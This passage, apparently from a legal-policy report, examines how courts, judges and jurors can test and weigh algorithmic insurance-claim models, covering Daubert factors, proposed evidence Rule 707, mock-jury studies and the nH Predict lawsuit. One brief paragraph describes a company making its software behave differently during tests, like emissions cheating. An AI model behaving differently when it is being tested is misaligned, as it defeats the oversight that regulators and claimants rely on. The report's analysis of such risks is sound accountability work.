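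Being able to test the model during an internal appeal would be especially useful to patients in employer plans, because they could put the results in the claim file. ERISA judges usually read only that file, so tests carried out after a lawsuit begins may come too late.

The details of Stewart's scheme need work. He set the 15-point threshold above the 2 to 5 points of random variation he expects between equivalent inputs, but he bases that estimate on informal testing that nobody has validated. The scheme also mostly tests whether irrelevant details change the result, such as different wording for the same symptom, while the woman with the broken hip complains that a relevant fact was left out. He lists health care among the fields with full access and insurance among those with limited access, but doesn't say clearly where a health insurer belongs.

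### Objections to relying on tests

Insurers and their vendors will say the software is a trade secret. Counterfactual testing partly avoids this objection because it needs only inputs and outputs, and Stewart calculates that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complex model. The broader examination that Kleinberg and colleagues want is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it includes the training data. For a health insurer, that data would contain other patients' records. A judge can restrict such material to the parties' experts, but no judge oversees a patient who tests a model at home.

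A company might also make its software behave differently during tests, as carmakers have done with emissions. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to log any difference between how the software processes tests and ordinary claims.

Nobody would hire an expert to dispute a claim decision over a $350 blood test. In Stewart's resolved cases, government agencies obtained at least some evidence in all 34 of theirs, while the challengers with the fewest resources did so in 23 of 32. He proposes running standard tests automatically on request and using public money to pay for help with difficult cases. He estimates that the testing systems would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, but he bases this on the cost of handling credit-report disputes and requests for personal data, not on a trial. In a class action, thousands of claimants could share one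 set of tests if the same version of the program had handled all their claims.

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose components are fixed and stored, and acknowledge that some companies retrain their models too quickly to reconstruct an earlier version. Stewart would require organizations to keep the version that made each decision, with a presumption in the claimant's favor if they did not. An insurer that rents a language model from another company may not control when that company withdraws it, so its contract would have to guarantee access to old versions.

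Even when a program is well preserved, experts who examine it may find a pattern without learning why one claim failed. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that Georgia imposed the death penalty more often when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the statistics did not prove discrimination in his case. Similarly, an expert might prove that a model underestimates the stays of 30% of patients without proving that it was wrong about a particular patient.

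Rerunning the program on the patient's own file gives the jury much more specific evidence about her case than general statistics do. If adding the fall raises the estimate by six days, the jury knows that the omission affected the number. The rerun doesn't show whether anyone at the insurer noticed the omission, or why they thought 17 days was enough. Where liability depends on what the insurer knew, her lawyer still has to question the people who used the program.

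## Whether judges can assess an algorithm's reliability

An expert for the woman with the broken hip may have rerun the insurer's model and found that its input data didn't include her fall. Before a jury can hear this, a judge has to decide whether the expert's method is sound. If there is no jury, the judge must also decide what the results prove. Few judges have any training in statistics or programming, but how much that matters depends on what the law requires them to decide.

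### What a judge has to decide

In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert witness must show that it is more likely than not that her opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that she applied those methods reliably to the case. The judge does not have to decide whether the expert is right.

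A judge who reviews a written record has less to decide and usually has less evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a Social Security case, an expert estimated how many jobs a disabled construction worker could still do, but refused to hand over the surveys behind her numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. If courts extended that reasoning to software, an agency might be able to rely on a model's estimate without disclosing the data behind it. That would go further than *Biestek*, where the worker's lawyer could at least question the expert.

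A judge sitting without a jury also finds the facts, as in most English civil trials and in ERISA cases where the judge considers the claim afresh. She may have to decide whether a program worked properly, or whether its estimate was right for one patient. This is the hardest of these tasks, although she can hear experts from both sides and question them herself.

### The Daubert factors applied to a claims model

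The Daubert standard, from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), is the test US federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to be heard. Before *Daubert*, they mainly asked whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* explains that *Daubert* required judges to understand the method themselves.

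The Supreme Court suggested five factors. *Black Robes and White Coats*, an article about medical experts, describes them as a flexible framework, so a judge may give some little weight. The table applies each factor to a model that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care.

| Factor | What a judge could ask | An answer that should not satisfy her |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone compared the estimates with how long patients needed care? | The estimates match past stays, including stays the insurer cut short |
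| Error rate | How often does the model call a patient ready to leave when she isn't? | The model is right about most patients |
| Peer review | Have independent researchers examined the method and published their results? | The vendor has published a white paper |
| Standards | Do written rules set out which version to use, for which patients, with which inputs? | Staff use their own judgment about when to rely on it |
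| General acceptance | Do rehabilitation doctors accept the model as a basis for ending care? | Most large insurers have bought it |

The error rate is the easiest factor to misunderstand, because one test can produce several. Suppose independent doctors examine 1,000 patients on the day the model says whether each is ready to leave. These are invented results:

| | Model says ready | Model says not ready | Total |
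|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors say ready | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Doctors say not ready | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The model was wrong about 120 of the 1,000 patients, so the vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 12%. The insurer, which stops paying only when the model predicts that a patient is ready to go home, can report that 60 of the 800 such predictions were wrong, or 7.5%. But the model would have sent home 60 of the 200 patients who still needed care, or 30%. That 30% matters most to a patient who says she wasn't ready. A judge who asks only for "the error rate" may hear 7.5% and admit the estimate without learning about the 30%.

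Some courts have excluded expert opinions that relied on AI tools. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, discusses two such cases. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded an expert who had used two commercial tools to value patents. He couldn't explain how one tool calculated its scores, and he had weighted every factor in the other equally without a reason. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge rejected damages calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. The expert couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court repeatedly asked Copilot one question and got a different figure each time.

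The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, concludes from such cases that courts are applying Daubert to AI quite well. New York, however, still uses the older general acceptance test. The cases are encouraging, but they were easy because neither expert could explain his own work. A judge would find it harder to choose between two competent statisticians who disagreed about whether a model's tests covered patients like the one in the case.

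### What judges know about science

The best-known evidence on judges' scientific knowledge is 25 years old. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, but only about 4% clearly understood error rates and about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong.

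Most of those judges have probably retired, and the survey may have understated what they could do in court. The researchers asked them by telephone to explain the concepts unaided, whereas a judge ruling on expert testimony has written arguments from both sides. Still, the judges did worst on testing and error rates, the concepts that matter most when assessing a predictive model.

A newer survey is somewhat more encouraging about judges' knowledge. CSAFE (2025), a US research center for forensic science, summarized the answers of 164 judges from 39 states. The judges considered DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence, and bite marks and shoe prints the least. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers did. All of them had attended courses at the National Judicial College, so they may know more than judges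 in general. Judges with more training said they excluded more evidence, but this doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence.

Judges may also be too easily reassured by a respected institution's name. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, cites research by de Roo and colleagues in which judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers struggled to recognize flawed forensic reports and looked less closely at reports from well-known institutions. A judge might similarly trust a model because a large health insurer or a famous technology company built it.

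These studies concern science in general and forensic evidence in particular. Judges have heard evidence about fingerprints and DNA for decades, but many have never ruled on a machine-learning model. We therefore can't infer from the results how well judges would assess claims software, though the results give little reason to expect judges to notice a misleading error rate if neither side's lawyer points it out.

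### What courts examined in three cases

Three American cases show how much depends on the evidence that reaches the judge.

| Case | What the algorithm did | What the court could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | Scored a defendant's risk of reoffending | His answers and scores, but not how the program weighed them | Judges may consider the scores, with written warnings |
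| *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (Texas, 2017) | Rated teachers by their students' test results | Evidence that teachers could not verify their own scores | The teachers' due process claim could go to trial |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho, 2016) | Set care budgets for disabled adults on Medicaid | How the state built the formula, and from what data | The formula was unconstitutionally unreliable |

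Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. Its developer treated the formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information that went into the program and the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the secrecy and about doubts over the scores' accuracy for minority defendants. The court had refused the developer's offer to file a brief, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

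The Houston school district used secret scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district conceded that nobody could independently verify a teacher's score, and correcting one mistake could have meant recalculating everyone else's. Stephen Smith, the federal judge, held that a jury could find the process unfair because teachers had no way to discover errors. He did not need to decide whether the formula was accurate. He rejected the separate claim that the scores were too irrational for a government to use, because the Constitution sets a very low standard for rationality. The parties later settled.

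The Idaho case came closest to a real assessment of reliability. The state had calculated budgets with a formula based on past spending and, according to its records, had discarded about two-thirds of the original data because of gaps and errors. Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the remaining data could not support reliable budgets, and he ordered regular testing. He could reach this conclusion without reading code because he needed to know only where the data came from, how much of it the state had discarded, and whether anyone had checked the results.

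The three courts also answered different legal questions, so access to evidence doesn't fully explain the different results. COMPAS was one consideration among several at Loomis's sentencing, while Idaho's formula largely determined how much care a person could buy. But the cases fit the pattern in Stewart's data, in which challengers rarely won without evidence. They also suggest that a judge can assess a model competently once lawyers present its flaws as ordinary questions about data and testing.

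### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal is a closer comparison, because two judges assessed the same software. Horizon was the accounting system in local post offices, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office usually demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

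Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself and had no expert to examine Horizon. In 2007, the judge found that the system had been working properly and held him responsible for the loss. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, and went bankrupt.

In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser reached the opposite conclusion in *Bates v Post Office*, a lawsuit by about 550 sub-postmasters. He heard experts from both sides and had access to internal records of known faults. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust." The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest in 2024.

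Without the fault records, Castleton could show only that he didn't know where the money had gone. The second judge had far more evidence, but it took hundreds of claimants with outside funding to put it before him, and few policyholders could do the same.

The law made his position worse, because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working before they used its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it seemed impractical. The presumption saves courts from hearing an engineer whenever someone produces a bank statement, but it means that a defendant must find evidence of a fault when the other side has all the records. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption, but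 only for criminal cases, and changes limited to those cases would not help someone suing an insurer.

Even without the presumption, proving that a computer worked correctly would not prove that its prediction was sound. Horizon failed because it recorded transactions wrongly, but a claims model can run exactly as its developers intended and still underestimate how long a patient will need care. To detect that kind of error, courts need evidence of testing, which a log of software faults may not include.

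### Proposed Rule 707

US judges have debated whether AI needs its own evidence rule. According to Eckert Seamans' *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for public comment. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments."

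*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the gap the committee wanted to fill. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but "has no idea how the system works." Rule 702 does not clearly apply because she isn't testifying as an expert. Similarly, a clerk in a claims case might testify that the insurer's program estimated a stay of seventeen days. The ordinary rules on authenticity require only enough evidence for a jury to find that the printout is what the insurer claims, and such evidence does little to show whether the estimate is reliable.

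#### What the commenters said

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Witnesses at a January hearing were skeptical too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

Many critics thought the proposed rule unnecessary. Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department told the committee that parties offering AI evidence without an expert remained a largely hypothetical problem. It preferred no rule and said that judges can already insist on an expert. The federal magistrate judges' association wanted to see what problems arose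 before the committee wrote a rule.

Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first proposed the idea, replied that without the rule a party could avoid Rule 702 by leaving out the expert. This rebuts the ABA's objection, which is correct only when an expert testifies. It is weaker against the Justice Department's, because a gap in the rules does little harm if few litigants use it. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence in criminal cases.

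The law professor Jeffrey Bellin also sees a gap when non-experts repeat what an AI system told them, but he would fill it differently. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the summary of his article, whose title proposes a "hearsay solution." Hearsay rules restrict using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true, largely because nobody can cross-examine the speaker when the statement is made. Furman's committee thought these rules were a poor fit for AI output, because their usual remedy is cross-examination and a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program.

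Others objected to how the rule would work. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) favored a rule but wanted it to require an expert every time, because no one can put questions to a vendor's documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that what makes a person's opinion reliable differs from what makes an AI system reliable. Capra replied that if the standards differed, judges would apply one when an expert relied on a program and another when a party offered the same output without an expert.

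The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. Lawyers feared having to defend the reliability of emails, truck logs and fetal heart monitors. The National Health Law Program, which represents low-income patients, asked the committee to protect the use of ordinary factual evidence produced by computers. These critics overlooked that the draft applied only to conclusions that would otherwise need an expert, but the boundary is not always obvious. Many claims systems both record facts, such as by copying a patient's mobility score into a report, and draw conclusions, such as by using that score to predict when she can go home.

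#### The revised draft and the October panels

The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

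Under the explanatory note attached to the new draft, judges should consider whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether an outsider could reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. They should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but evidence of a low error rate could overcome that problem. This is a sensible compromise for judges with little technical training, because they can understand a well-designed test of a model without understanding the model itself, provided they ask which error rate the test measured.

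Even so, on May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment yet. It first wanted to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers and to find out whether a rule was necessary.

Those experts met with the committee on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft borrows its definition from a federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Cigna's code-matching program, PxDx, could easily fit that definition, although Cigna says it is not AI. If the definition covered only machine learning, a party could rely on a crude set of fixed rules without showing that the rules were reliable.

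Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which mostly represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, raised another problem before the meeting in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It asked whether the other side could properly test AI evidence at trial if a judge admitted it and no expert testified. Under the revised draft, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. The note suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong, but that is a weak substitute for cross-examination.

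The project may now stall. Overley (2026) reported in Law360 on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the pace of technology and the definition of AI. The committee had not formally abandoned the rule by then.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario has moved closer to adopting its own rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in early November that the text of the rules was due that month. A member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals writes in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) that the province's rules committee has sent them to the attorney general for approval.

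The subcommittee consulted lawyers in 2025 on a definition of AI, requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, a procedure for challenging that evidence's authenticity, and a process for expert reports that use AI. Parties would have to disclose which system they used, what prompts they gave it, and how its developers trained it. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, much as the ABA had, that existing law could already handle such evidence.

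Disclosing prompts would have exposed the problem in *Weber* before the expert testified. Disclosing training methods may be harder for an insurer that rents its model from another company, since the insurer may not know them.

### Evidence in court and decisions already made

Rule 707 would govern evidence offered in court. A denied claimant usually wants the court to review a decision that software has already helped to make, so the software's output can be part of what the court reviews.

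Suppose the woman with the broken hip had private coverage and sued in federal court for bad faith. If her insurer offered the estimate of seventeen days to prove that she was ready to go home, it would be using the model's output as expert evidence, and the rule would apply. But the insurer could instead offer the estimate to show that it had a reason to stop paying, even if the estimate was wrong. The rule probably wouldn't apply to that use, although the jury might still take the estimate as evidence of her condition.

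The patient may also want the jury to see the estimate, to show that the insurer relied on a poor prediction and ignored her therapy notes. Requiring her to prove the model reliable before she could argue that it was unreliable would make no sense. A workable rule therefore has to depend on why a party offers the output, and judges would need to enforce that distinction.

Rule 707 would have even less effect in cases that judges decide on a written record. In most ERISA cases, nobody offers the estimate as new evidence at a trial. Social Security and Medicare claims go through hearings where the federal rules of evidence do not apply. Judges in these cases could still use the questions in the draft note when deciding whether a denial was reasonable or supported by enough evidence, but the file often would not contain the answers.

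No rule of evidence requires an insurer to test a model before using it on patients. If the insurer never tested it, a judge has no error rate to evaluate, however well she understands statistics. But in a bad-faith case, she or a jury can ask whether it was reasonable to stop paying for someone's care based on an untested model's prediction.

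## Whether jurors can assess decisions made with an algorithm

If a judge admits the expert's reruns of the insurer's model, the jury in the case of the woman with the broken hip has to decide what the reruns prove. This may call on three different abilities, and a juror could be good at one and poor at another. Jurors may need to understand how the model turns facts about a patient into an estimate of seventeen days, and to give its error rate the right weight. They must also decide how to divide the blame among the nurse who stopped the payments, the program, and the company that chose it.

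Researchers usually study this question with mock jurors, who read or watch a hypothetical case and give a verdict. The experiments involving AI mostly measured blame, though a few also show how people react to error rates. Evidence on whether jurors understand a technical method comes mainly from older research on other sciences.

### Scientific and statistical evidence

Jurors can miss serious flaws in an expert's method. In 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 jury-eligible people a written case in which an expert described his research on witnesses' memory. Participants rated the research lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result. If developers tested a nursing-home model only against stays the insurer had cut short,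 that would be another of these less obvious flaws.

Courts rely on opposing experts to expose such flaws. Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at noticing flaws in the first expert's research. If the same happens in claims cases, an insurer's expert could make jurors doubt a sound test of the model about as easily as a flawed one.

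Jurors can also misinterpret statistics. In experiments that Thompson and Schumann published in 1987, many participants accepted a lawyer's fallacious argument about what a forensic match proved. In one such argument, the lawyer presents the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that the defendant is innocent. A juror would make a similar mistake if she heard that a model wrongly labels 30% of patients who still need care as ready to go home, and concluded that a patient labeled ready had a 30% chance of still needing care. In the invented test of 1,000 patients, that chance was 7.5%.

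Deliberation seems to help jurors somewhat. In a 2011 study by Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 60 mock juries watched a trial involving DNA evidence, and discussion modestly improved the jurors' understanding. Lawyers can also ask less of jurors, who don't need to understand a model to follow an expert's explanation that adding the patient's fall raised the estimate from 17 days to 23.

### Radiologists who disagree with AI

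The best evidence on how jurors treat a person who disagrees with AI comes from radiology. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist whose patient had sued him. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

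| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared clearly worse when the AI had found what he missed. When the AI had missed it too, he fared about the same as he did with no AI.

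In the brain bleed case, learning that half of the AI's alarms were false helped the radiologist, and participants judged him about as they would have if no AI had been involved. In the cancer case, learning the error rates lowered the figures by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

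These results show that people respond to an error rate, but not that they weigh it correctly. If one emergency scan in 20 shows a bleed, an alarm that is false half the time still raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, which is a good reason to look carefully. Yet participants treated a radiologist who dismissed such an alarm much like one who had received no alarm.

The 1% figure is also easy to misread. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, an AI with both of these error rates would miss about 18% of all bleeds, even though only 1% of the scans it cleared would contain one. A juror who thought the AI missed only one bleed in 100 would greatly overrate the AI, and might then excuse the radiologist for missing a bleed that such a good AI had also missed. An insurer could benefit in the same way by telling the jury about the 7.5% but not the 30%.

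The same team then tested whether the radiologist could protect himself by working differently. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about the brain bleed and the AI's correct alarm. Some read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that he had interpreted it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times.

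In the first group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the lower figure is close to the earlier result for a case without AI.

The second radiologist may not have deserved less blame, since he missed the bleed twice. Participants may have given him credit for forming his own opinion before he saw the AI's result, or just for looking twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result already in front of him. The researchers also expect the extra reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*,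 but they measured blame, not accuracy.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

An earlier experiment found a similar preference for doctors who accept AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analyzed the answers of 1,356 US adults, who each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

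Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 and published the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
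| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, the AI's support added 1.22 points, whether that dose was standard or high. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one added 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI's advice. In 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29.

Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held up, but the effect of the AI's support was only about a third as large in the second survey. The two surveys differed in their samples and wording, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean people have become less impressed by AI. It does make the earlier figure a poor basis for predicting verdicts.

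Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors in Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, but they too rated a colleague who rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). If clinicians decided claims disputes instead of jurors, the software's recommendation may therefore still influence how they judge the reviewer.

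### When people blame the machine

In these medical cases, participants could only blame the doctor or excuse him. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let 199 mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person using it and the AI itself. Their cases included a leaked manuscript and a business whose data was deleted. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

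The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three people had started with the same division in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it among the victim, the company and the user in proportion to the shares they already had. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share.

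Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user. Under a stricter count, which excludes increases that only keep the others' shares in proportion to one another, 26 of 95 answers (27%) did so. The result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for the system.

In a claims case, the program's user would usually be an adjuster who works for the insurer, so shifting blame from the program to the adjuster would not normally reduce what the insurer pays. Shifting blame to the patient, for instance because her facility sent incomplete notes, could help the insurer more.

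People seem to blame machines more than humans in some situations but not in others. Nguyen and colleagues cite one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human had both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

The study closest to a denied claim suggests that people judge a decision more harshly when an algorithm was involved. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report for the research organization RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 5,000 US adults. In one scenario, a state wrongly denied unemployment benefits to an eligible worker after flagging the application as possible fraud. When an algorithm had flagged it, 70% called the process unfair, compared with 41.5% when officials had. Some respondents had already read about an algorithm rejecting a job applicant, which made them more critical.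 But among those whose first scenario involved only people, the figures were still about 65% and 40%.

Respondents were also more likely to expect the algorithm to make too many wrong decisions (72% versus 56%) and to say that its process was not transparent (60% versus 46%). They were not significantly more likely to suspect that it was biased.

Treyger and colleagues infer that juries would probably judge an algorithm more harshly than a person. The survey supports this only indirectly, because respondents rated the fairness of a process and did not decide whether anyone was liable. Of those who thought the algorithm's process unfair, 87% said that in the worker's place they would probably complain or appeal, compared with 80% of those who thought the officials' process unfair. People may overestimate how likely they are to appeal, since few patients appeal real denials.

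### From a survey answer to a verdict

Participants in the medical experiments read a short description and answered alone, without hearing cross-examination or opposing experts. Like real jurors, they knew from the start that the patient had been harmed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to forgive a specialist for missing it. A jury that knows the woman fell again at home may likewise think the therapy note about her earlier fall should have been enough to decide the claim.

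Deliberation could make the differences larger or smaller. Suppose a jury of 12 always adopts the view that most of its members hold at the start. With the percentages from the second radiology experiment, about 94% of juries would start with a majority for the patient if the radiologist read the scan once, but only about 47% would if he read it twice. Real juries don't follow so simple a rule, and discussion could correct jurors' individual mistakes. Still, the calculation suggests that a modest shift in individual opinion can matter a good deal to a defendant.

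Extending these findings from medical negligence to insurance is harder. An insurer saves money by refusing a claim, whereas a radiologist gains nothing by missing a bleed, and jurors may be less forgiving when a mistake was profitable. In many states, jurors must also decide what the insurer knew, but the experiments didn't ask participants what the radiologist knew. Older research by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues summarize, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sue. When a patient sues her insurer, the first attitude would help her and the second would hurt her. None of these experiments presented mock jurors with a denied insurance claim, so they can't show which attitude would prevail.

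### What the prospect of trial teaches a reviewer

Baird believes verdicts like these would give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that if a radiologist disagrees and turns out to be wrong, the disagreement will be used against him. The radiologist may therefore order follow-up tests he thinks are unnecessary. These tests cause the patient anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

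The pattern would differ for claims reviewers, because people sue over denials and hardly ever over payments. The table applies the radiology results to a nurse reviewing a claim, assuming jurors would react to her the same way.

| Software recommends | Nurse decides | Risk of a lawsuit | How the software affects her defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payment | Very low | Seldom matters |
| Payment | Denial | Yes | Hurts it, because she rejected advice that favored the patient |
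| Denial | Denial | Yes | Makes little difference, or helps if jurors hear an impressive error rate |
| Denial | Payment | Very low | Seldom matters |

So the prospect of a trial encourages a nurse to agree with the software mainly when it recommends payment. She may pay even if she thinks the software is too generous, which adds to premiums. When the software recommends denial, she can avoid a lawsuit by overriding it and paying. If she denies the claim, she is more likely to be influenced by her own judgment, automation bias or her managers' targets than by fear of a jury.

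Even the protection for patients whose claims the software would pay may rarely apply. When software approves simple requests automatically and passes only the rest to staff, reviewers seldom see a recommendation to pay that they could reject. An insurer could also avoid awkward evidence by configuring its software never to record such a recommendation.

The insurer itself has more to gain when the nurse and the program agree. If a jury hears that a nurse judged that the patient could go home and a program with a low error rate gave the same result, the denial may look better than if the nurse had decided alone. That is reasonable if the nurse examined the patient's notes independently and the error rate measures the right thing. If the program's estimate influenced her, the jury is counting that estimate twice.

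This problem would be addressed if the nurse recorded her own assessment before seeing the estimate, and the double-reading experiment suggests that jurors might give the insurer credit for it. But participants in that experiment had no reason to doubt that the radiologist had really read the scan twice. In a claims case, the patient's lawyer could ask for the computer logs and find that the nurse spent only a few seconds on each first assessment. The experiment does not show how much credit jurors would give the insurer after hearing that.

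## What lawsuits and inquiries over automated denials have shown

Claimants have taken several insurers and government agencies to court over automated decisions. In these cases, courts may mostly decide whether the insurer or agency kept its promises, gave reasons and followed the law, and seldom have to evaluate a model's code, its data or the weight it gives each fact. If so, the gaps in judges' and jurors' statistical knowledge matter less than the research suggests.

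The most complete insurance example is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action over the length-of-stay tool nH Predict. Patients and their families filed it in Minnesota in November 2023. No jury has heard the case, so the plaintiffs' claims about UnitedHealth remain allegations.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

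nH Predict compares a new patient with similar patients in a database of about six million and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it also estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy she will receive, the risk that she will return to the hospital, and where similar patients went afterward. Neither side has publicly explained how the tool decides which patients are similar.

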